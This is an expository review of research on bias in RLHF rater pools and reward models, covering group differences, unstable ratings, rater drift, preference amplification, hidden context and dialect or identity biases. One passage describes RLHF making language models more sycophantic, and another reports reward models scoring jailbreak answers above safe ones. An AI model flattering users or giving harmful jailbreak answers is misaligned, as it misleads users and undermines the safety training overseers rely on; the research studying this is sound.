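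Text matters most in these data, but the share of variance it explains depends on which tweets the researchers collect. If many are blatantly sexist and many others plainly harmless, nearly everyone will agree on them, and the text will explain most of the variance however raters split on the doubtful cases. Some group differences in the same model are large. Latino raters had 0.46 times the odds of White raters of calling a given tweet sexist, and raters living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those living in Europe. Men and women did not differ significantly. Even the large differences rarely change the label, because most tweets are so clear-cut. If one group calls half of all tweets sexist, an odds ratio of 0.46 lowers the other group's rate only to about 45 per cent by a standard approximation, and a ratio of 0.06 lowers it to about a third.

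Averaging ratings over many texts can also hide differences between raters that run in opposite directions. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, cite earlier research in which more conservative raters saw less toxicity than others in anti-Black statements but more in posts written in African American English. An average over both kinds of text might show no difference between conservatives and other raters.

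Maurer and colleagues looked for such patterns in four datasets of harmful language. They combined more than 300 features of the texts with up to 19 traits and attitudes of the raters, and gave each rater and each text its own baseline. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no trait had a reliable effect by itself, but some did in combination. In one dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings of offensiveness more than younger people's. In the other, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. The method shrinks small effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest differences like those that Ali and colleagues found.

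To check whether such effects recur, they randomly split a dataset's 4,309 raters, who came from several countries, into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A developer who replaces one pool of raters with another of the same demographic make-up should therefore expect somewhat different ratings.

### A weak predictor can still shift an average

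Ali and colleagues found that groups differ on average, while Orlikowski and colleagues found that knowing a rater's group helps little in predicting that person's ratings. Both findings can be true. If 58 per cent of city dwellers and 42 per cent of country dwellers prefer answer A to answer B, someone who knows where a rater lives can guess their choice correctly 58 per cent of the time, which isn't much better than tossing a coin. In that example, if 40 per cent of the population live in cities, place of residence explains about 2.5 per cent of the variance in choices.

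In that population, 48.4 per cent prefer A, so B wins narrowly. But if 80 per cent of the rater pool live in cities, 54.8 per cent of the pool will prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model would put A ahead by 0.19, although in the population it is behind by 0.06. The shift follows from a simple formula:

$$\text{shift} = (\text{group's share of pool} - \text{group's share of population}) \times \text{gap between groups}$$

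Here the shift is (0.8 − 0.4) × 16, or 6.4 percentage points. It doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so recruiting more raters in the same proportions would not reduce it. With 1,000 raters, the standard error would be 1.6 points, so A's lead would look statistically secure. Giving more weight to country dwellers' choices would correct the result if those in the pool choose as other country dwellers do.

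The differences that Ali and colleagues found are smaller than this. By the figures in the table, if half of women find an answer toxic, the gap between women and men is about 5 points. If half the population is male, a pool that is 80 per cent male would shift the result by only about 1.5 points. If Black people make up 13 per cent of a population, leaving them out of the pool would shift ratings of emotional awareness by a little over 1 point. Shifts this small reverse only close decisions, but they can push thousands of comparisons in the same direction. A pool can also be skewed on several traits at once, and the shifts may add up.

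Drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups is known as the ecological fallacy. W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. US states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, yet immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, because they had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cites Robinson when it warns against assuming that a person's group determines how that person labels text. In the example above, a developer who treats every city dweller as a vote for A will be wrong about the 42 per cent who prefer B.

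Developers take the same risk when they tell a language model to label text as a person of a given age, gender and ethnicity would. Mohammadi and colleagues tried this on the sexist tweets and found little benefit. Adding a persona lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 from 66 to 64 per cent in English and from 64 to 58 per cent in Spanish. GPT-4o's accuracy fell one point in English and rose two in Spanish.

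The make-up of a rater pool can matter even when traits predict individuals' ratings poorly. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test whether it does. Their score measures how often a model predicts single ratings correctly, and a group difference of a few points would barely change it.

### Where group differences are large

Differences between groups of raters depend heavily on what they are rating. Xu and Jurgens report that gender, race, age and politics influence labels mostly in socially charged tasks, such as judging toxicity or hate speech. Demographic traits do not consistently explain differences in ratings of word similarity, sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. Orlikowski and colleagues note that effects seem strongest when a text concerns the rater's own group, as when gay or transgender people rate homophobic comments. But the evidence is mixed even for toxicity,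 since Maurer and colleagues found no reliable effect of any single trait in two datasets of harmful language.

Ordinary helpfulness, which is much of what reward models are supposed to capture, seems to depend less on who is rating. Ali and colleagues found that raters' gender, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on helpfulness scores, and that age mattered for only one group. This evidence is limited, because all their prompts were about gender and the answers came from a weak model. Raters still gave the same answer different helpfulness scores 86 per cent of the time, no doubt partly because people are not consistent in their own ratings.

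Raters' attitudes may affect their ratings more than their demographics do. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people's moral values influenced their judgements of offensiveness more than their region or culture did. In the split-half test by Maurer and colleagues, the only trait with a reliable effect of its own in both halves was how much a rater cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm. Developers who recruit raters by age, gender and ethnicity could therefore match the population on all three and still have a pool with unusual moral views.

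## Ratings that do not record a stable preference

Raters who match the target population in every respect could still contaminate the criterion, because some would have no preference to report and others would respond to the wording of the question or the tone of the answer.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often barely related. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that work on human feedback has focused on how to combine ratings and neglected whether they express preferences at all.

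### Four types of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types. The examples in the table come from PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people. Each example shows one person's scores, out of 100, for the same reply on different occasions.

| Type | What the rater does | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference but gives a score anyway | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Discard the rating or give it less weight |
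| Constructed preference | Forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task or the reply | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

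If non-attitudes are random, they only add noise, which more raters will average out. Constructed preferences can do more damage because, when all the raters see the same wording, it may push them in the same direction and shift the average.

A rater can also have a stable preference about something other than what the rating is meant to measure. Suppose someone who has just lost a job asks a chatbot what to do, and three raters have to pick the most helpful answer. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the fullest account of unemployment benefits. Another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and picks the kindest answer. The third wants something the user can act on and picks a list of steps. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people.

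Consistency checks can't detect when raters disagree because they understood a question differently. If the developer repeats the question a month later, the raters will probably make the same choices again, so each will look reliable. The developer may then conclude that they have different values and train a separate model for each, when a clearer question would have removed the disagreement. To find the problem, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the instructions, or testing statistically whether a question works differently in different groups. Different interpretations could explain some of the differences between demographic groups in earlier studies, since raters often received little guidance on what a good answer was.

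### How often raters contradict themselves

To measure inconsistency in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated replies to nearly identical messages. In 136 of the 683 pairs they found (20 per cent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Many of these are not contradictions, because in 71 of the 136 pairs the rater was scoring two different replies. The replies were identical in the other 65 pairs, and in 44 of those they also came from the same model.

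They also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56 per cent of similar pairs. That figure is even harder to accept. It closely matches the rate in a larger set of about 44,000 pairs, which they used to check their results. PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening message, and pairing those answers would produce about 40,000 pairs. The conflicting scores therefore probably come largely from people liking one model's answer better than another's, which the ratings were meant to record.

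The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They caution that these counts can't show how common either type is, because they examined only cases where the scores disagreed. The classification also relied on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a given reply. They assumed that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude.

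Researchers can measure instability directly by planning repeated questions in advance. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Depending on the comparison, people departed from their own usual choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the considerations were evenly balanced. Random choices would have produced a rate of about 35 per cent, so most participants did have preferences, though not entirely firm ones.

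Some of the changes may also have been improvements. Keswani and colleagues point out that people should be free to change their answer when they reconsider a moral question, and that a developer should follow the considered view but ignore a lapse caused by tiredness. A developer can't tell from the choices alone whether a rater had reconsidered or was tired.

There is less evidence of this kind about chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 cases, and in 59 per cent of the cases where they had originally found one answer only slightly better. Instability also depends on the task. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar two answers were, and every repeated judgement was within one point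 of the original on a five-point scale.

### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent raters are biased in one direction, and that removing them changes the results substantially. Their evidence comes from the dataset in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

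No request appears twice in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed a substitute for a repeat test. They sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}$$

They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. When they split the raters at the median, the more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average. Across raters, the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the average harm rating.

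According to the paper's abstract, removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests and moves the average rating by more than 13 points. Both figures seem too high. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11 per cent), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 requests. The 18.6 per cent appears to be the sum of the two counts, as a share of the 150 requests. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

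An 11 per cent change in safety labels would still matter, but it isn't clear that the filter removes noise. Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that range from harmless to plainly dangerous, with most in between, so a careful rater should give different scores to requests on the same theme.

Two raters might score the same five requests about self-harm, which get steadily worse. The first objects to the whole subject and gives scores of 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95. The second judges each request separately and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If he spreads his scores as widely on every other theme, his ratio will be about 1 and the filter will classify his preferences as weak or absent, even though he might give exactly the same scores a week later. If the first rater treats other subjects as harmless, her ratio will be close to zero and the filter will keep her. Her average for these requests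 is 90 and his is 50, so a filter that selects for people who judge by subject can also select for stricter people, even if nobody's ratings contain noise.

Some of the ratings look careless. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request clearly worse than the other in each of four pairs on the same subject. Raters scored the worse request as less harmful by more than 15 points 8 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. But to justify the filter, the researchers would have to show that it removes mainly careless raters.

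Leniency can also reflect a point of view. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio, so the filter doesn't simply remove one demographic group. But it removes lenient raters disproportionately, which makes a pool meant to represent the public less representative.

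Ghafouri and colleagues accept that strict thresholds may exclude valid ratings, that a rater may consistently measure the wrong thing, and that nobody has yet shown whether this filtering improves a reward model. They also propose a better test, in which each rater sees 5 to 8 per cent of the items twice, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Unlike the inconsistency ratio, this test could distinguish the careful rater in the example from someone who scores at random.

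### Confident answers and the wording of the question

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides direct evidence that raters respond to a confident tone, the example of a shared taste in the earlier algebra. The researchers told several language models to answer some requests authoritatively and others cautiously. One group of paid raters, who did not see these instructions, scored the overall quality of the answers, and another group, who also did not see them, marked specific errors. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

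Raters missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). The correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since better answers may also sound more assured, but the missed errors are hard to explain without it. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not fully unbiased.

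In a separate test, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. Asking raters about errors separately didn't fully solve this problem, because their general impression of an answer seems to have influenced their specific judgements. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request, the raters marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although the mismatch didn't affect whether its claims were true.

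The models in that study date from 2023, and newer evidence mostly concerns reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. The models may have learned this bias from raters, but a reward model's preferences are weak evidence of what its raters preferred. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for example, found that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than human raters did.

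Ratings can also depend on how a request is worded. PluriHarms contains two requests for instructions on pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One mentions overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms, the other manipulating "boron levels" and suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored them 100 and 0. On average the first scored 15 points higher, and 24 per cent of raters gave the two requests scores more than 30 points apart. Only 5 per cent did so for a pair of requests about public information on Goldman Sachs executives. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a reader might reasonably find the phrase about ignoring alarms more sinister. A follow-up survey of only 15 people tested two pairs of reworded requests and found a statistically significant effect of wording for one pair.

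Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently between two programmes for fighting a disease when the same outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people may choose one option over another, yet assign a higher value to the one they rejected when asked to put a number on each. A developer who asks raters for scores could therefore get a different ranking from one who asks the same raters to choose between options.

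*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted from a chatbot with how they rated its answers. The survey had not asked about length, formatting or refusal wording, but these were at least as closely associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it had asked about. Still, participants who cared most about a quality tended to favour models that other participants considered strong in it, and those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings. The differences between participants over length were stable, so an influence that a survey does not ask about can still be a lasting preference.

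### Voters who became harder to please

Raters can also change their standards over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied this using 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and choose a winner, declare a tie or vote that "both are bad". The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024 and cover pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

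Their explanation starts from a simple model. A voter perceives the quality of the two answers as $q_A$ and $q_B$, and has a threshold $r$ for what is acceptable. The voter rejects both answers if

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the answers are worth 60 and 50. With a threshold of 55, the voter picks A. If the threshold rises to 65, the voter rejects both, although A is still better than B and neither has changed. A voter who looks more closely and notices more flaws will also reject more answers, because the perceived quality falls. Votes can't distinguish between these two changes, and the researchers count both as becoming pickier.

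For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average over the whole period was 17.1 per cent. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. Relative verdicts were steadier in 2024, when the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 percentage points a month. That share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes and few models, so the claim of stability applies only to the later period.

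Harder questions may explain some of the rise in "both are bad" votes, but these votes still rose by 1.63 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and by 1.30 for easy, single-question prompts in English. The public log doesn't include the text of the prompts, so some change in what people asked could have escaped these controls. Changes to the website may also have contributed, but the votes rose even between the 56 changes to the voting page's code, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how finely the researchers divided the period. The rise also appeared among models whose answers had kept a stable length, which makes hidden changes to the models a less likely explanation.

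A change in who was voting can't explain the whole rise either. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, and by 2.30 when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart. The log identifies voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people. Voters who joined later were also stricter from their first vote. The most likely reason is that people had become used to better AI, but average model quality rose almost steadily over time, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

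A developer who monitored only one of these models would have concluded that it was getting worse. Chen and colleagues propose using other, unchanged models as a reference. If "both are bad" votes for a model rise by 7 points in five months and those for unrelated, unchanged pairs also rise by 7, the voters have probably changed. If the other pairs rise by only 2, the remaining 5 points need another explanation. They tested this on 18 unchanged models, estimating the drift for each from pairs that did not include it. Correcting for this drift reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, although three models still had a significant rise.

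The correction removes a change in standards that affects all models alike. It would not remove a constant taste for confident answers, because the reference models' votes contain it too. The drift isn't contamination if the aim is to measure whether people are satisfied today, because their higher standards then belong in the criterion. It becomes a problem when a developer pools "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years as though the words had kept the same meaning.

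A rater's standards might also shift with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. In their illustration, raters produce 20 per cent of labels under strain and are then 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, which moves the overall preference by 3 points. As with any bias that raters share, a test on their own held-out labels would not reveal this shift. The paper proposes an audit, with predictions and a pilot plan, but has no data from raters. The pilot would look for the pattern in language models' answers, so even a positive result wouldn't show that raters' stress had caused it.

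## What a reward model learns from a skewed rater pool

A reward model is usually trained on raters' choices with no record of who the raters were, how strongly they felt or how they understood the question. A modest slant among the raters can then grow much larger when a language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### From a majority to a near-certainty

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers and 80 of them choose A. The Bradley-Terry model scores A above B by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The gap would be the same whether the other 20 found A slightly worse or appalling, because in both cases they can only choose B.

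The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as, called the reference model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give in a slightly different notation, is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

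Here π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y to request x, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and r is the reward model's score. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's score minus B's. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 1.39, that factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model will give B about once in a million, although a fifth of the raters chose it.

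The table shows how often the trained model gives answer A, again from an even start.

| Raters who choose A | Score gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

When β is 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At lower values, it exaggerates the majority's share. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

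The same arithmetic amplifies the effect of a skewed pool. In the earlier example of city and country dwellers, 48.4 per cent of the population preferred A, compared with 54.8 per cent of a pool that had too many city dwellers. With β at 0.1, a model trained on the whole population's choices would give answer A 35 per cent of the time, and one trained on the pool's choices would give it 87 per cent.

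These figures describe an ideal solution that real training may not reach. They assume that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly, that there are only two possible answers, and that the developer trains until nothing improves, though developers often stop earlier. The result also depends on the reference model. If that model was a thousand times more likely to give B than A, the million-fold factor leaves A ahead by only about a thousand to one.

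Reward models may capture the split among raters less accurately than assumed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs on which raters agreed and pairs on which they disagreed, even when the training data included every rater's label instead of one combined verdict. If a reward model scores a 60–40 pair as though it were an 80–20 pair, further training on its scores will favor the majority's choice as strongly as if most raters had agreed.

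Developers sometimes want the majority's preference amplified. If 80 raters recognise the correct dose of a medicine and 20 don't, a model that gives the wrong dose a fifth of the time would be dangerous. Amplification is a problem when the 20 wanted something different for good reasons, or when the 80 share a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one such bias mathematically. If raters tend to favour answers that affirm the user's stance, the reward model learns to favour agreement, and optimisation can then make the language model more sycophantic than it was at the start.

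### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" describes a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students may miss out on money they need for college.

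Suppose 80 per cent of the customers have high incomes, and reading about the grant inconveniences each of them by 1 unit. If the information is worth 10 units to each low-income student, including it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 units. If it is worth only 2 units, the average is −0.4 and the chatbot should leave it out. In both cases 80 per cent of raters would prefer the answer without the grant and 20 per cent the answer with it, so the company could not work out which case it is in, however much of this data it collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit.

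Asking raters how much they care would supply the missing information, but they might exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparisons alone can be enough if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the reward model's ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet it, because income greatly changes the value of one particular answer.

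The reward model instead learns a ranking that resembles the result of an election under the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards candidates for ranking well against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues define an answer's Borda count as the average share of choices it wins against the alternatives. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores rank answers exactly by Borda count if the data are unlimited, the pairs are chosen uniformly at random, and the reward model can give any answer any score. They also add a small penalty on large scores to the proof so that a solution always exists.

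This order can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B has the best average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results scores B about 0.3 higher than A, so it predicts that 58 per cent of raters would choose B over A, although 60 per cent chose A. Without C in the data, A would have scored 0.41 higher than B. The order of two answers can therefore depend on a third answer that every rater thinks is worse than B.

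*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, treats this failure to pick the head-to-head winner as one that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. It also cites a limit to the comparison with elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless answers and changes while the developer is still collecting data. Pooling doesn't always favour the larger group, and B is not an unreasonable result here, since no rater puts it last.

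The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 raters who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A wins. Paid raters have little to gain from lying this way, but a group that wants to promote a cause might do it.

Developers can create hidden context themselves by combining comparisons made on different criteria. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4 per cent of the time. The model trained on harmlessness did so only 3.7 per cent of the time, but was no better than chance at picking the more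 helpful answer to ordinary requests. The model trained on both preferred the harmful answer to jailbreaks 25.1 per cent of the time.

They also trained a version that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that the choices conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range cut the combined model's failure rate to 13.4 per cent, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The range doesn't show who disagreed or whether they had good reason to.

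### Whose opinions score highly

Outsiders can rarely find out who rated the data behind a reward model, but they can examine the model's scores. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this for seven open reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a standard test. Its main source was 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to every question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

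How closely a reward model matched people depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, PRISM, agreement with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and hardly consistent for US citizenship (0.05). The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

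Some of this consistency may come from the method. The conversion to percentages depends on how widely a model's scores are spread, which is largely arbitrary. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but makes the percentages more lopsided. A model whose scores lie close together will produce nearly equal percentages, so it will look most like the groups whose opinions are most evenly divided. Several such models could therefore resemble the same groups even if they ranked the answers differently.

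Elle also tried to steer the models towards particular groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group's answer. None of these worked reliably, and most models matched a group better without the added text. Developers therefore can't rely on a prompt to make a reward model reflect people missing from its rater pool. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, and newer models might respond better.

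### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. A rule-based program translated 1,843 examples from RewardBench, each made up of a request, a better answer and a worse one. The models' accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one example, a user asked for help with blood test results. One model favoured the cautious answer in mainstream English, but favoured an enthusiastic offer to interpret the results when the answers were in African American Language.

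All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of an answer than to its translation into African American Language. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. The tweets were unusual inputs for a reward model because they didn't respond to a request. African American Language speakers who checked the translations' pronunciation rules thought the results preserved the meaning well but rated their naturalness at only 3 out of 5, so the models may have been penalising unnatural English as well as the dialect.

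Newer evidence is also mixed. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that reward models gave higher scores to single words found only in African American English than to words found only in standard English. But they penalised the dialect in full passages of reasoning, and the size of the penalty varied by task and model.

It also isn't obvious which dialect a model should prefer. Mire and colleagues found that all 17 models they audited favoured answers in mainstream English even when the request was in African American Language. That isn't necessarily contamination, since in research they cite, speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is easier to condemn, because a user's dialect shouldn't affect whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice.

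### The same answer from a different person

Other audits keep the answer the same and change who appears to be speaking. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on Reddit comments, using upvotes to judge which comment was better. They then added a short sentence such as "I am a woman" before an answer and checked whether its score changed.

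A reward model based on Llama 2 scored answers from a legal advice forum higher with "I am a woman" added than without it 98.8 per cent of the time. Much of this was a preference for any personal introduction, since answers with "I am a man" also outscored the same answers with no introduction in 93 per cent of cases. But when the two introductions were compared directly, the model preferred "I am a woman" about 90 per cent of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to only the worse answer in a pair lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am black" lowered it by 15.

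The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit comments tended to score "I am black" above "I am white". Models trained on Anthropic's data, in which a machine wrote the answers, tended to do the reverse and to score answers with no introduction at least as high as those with "I am white". Few chatbot answers begin by stating a race or gender, so the test provides little evidence of how often this matters in practice, but it shows how much weight a reward model can put on a few words that have no bearing on the quality of the advice. Reward models for images have a similar weakness. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the person shown helped to predict an image's score.

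Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, changed the person in the request instead, which is closer to how people use chatbots. They wrote pairs of requests that differed only in whether someone was black or white, or female or male, and kept those where the difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each request, and a reward model called Skywork scored each answer under both versions of its request. The researchers included only answers that fit both versions without rewording.

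Identical answers scored higher under the white version 69.0 per cent of the time and under the male version 73.8 per cent of the time, with an average difference of about 0.24 in both cases. This does no harm by itself in the training method used, which compares only answers to the same request, so a bonus that every answer receives cancels out.

A smaller part of the difference doesn't cancel. Answers the language model had written for a male user gained 0.379 under the male version, but answers it had written for a female user gained only 0.088. The reward model therefore favoured answers that suited the person in the request, even though the answers didn't mention gender. By the formula for the ideal solution, with β at 0.1, the gap of 0.29 between these figures would change the odds between two answers by a factor of about 18. For race, the gap is 0.18 and the factor is about 6.

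Demir and colleagues then used Skywork to train a language model that had treated the groups almost alike. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful overall but also made them differ more between groups. Several modified training methods slowed the growth of these differences, but none prevented it.

### Raters or base model

These results may reflect both the raters and the language model that developers started with. This base model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and its habits can survive the raters' influence. A reward model could therefore agree best with Southerners even if Southerners didn't supply the labels.

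Christian and colleagues looked for such habits in ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models favoured words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success", more than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

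The most useful experiment held the raters constant by training one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons, with the same settings. The difference between the two models' values shrank only during the first third of training. In further tests, the Llama and Gemma models needed about 100,000 comparisons to become close, and models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed widely, although their training method deliberately preserved parts of the base model.

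One-word answers are a narrow test, but the design is strong because the two reward models had the same raters, so the raters can't explain the difference between them. An auditor who saw only the Llama model might have concluded that its raters prized independence, and one who saw only the Gemma model might have concluded the opposite.

Kumar and colleagues, however, concluded that the bias came mainly from the data. Before reward training, each of their base models had its own pattern of preferences for race and gender. After training on the same Reddit data, nearly all of them favoured "I am a woman" and "I am black".

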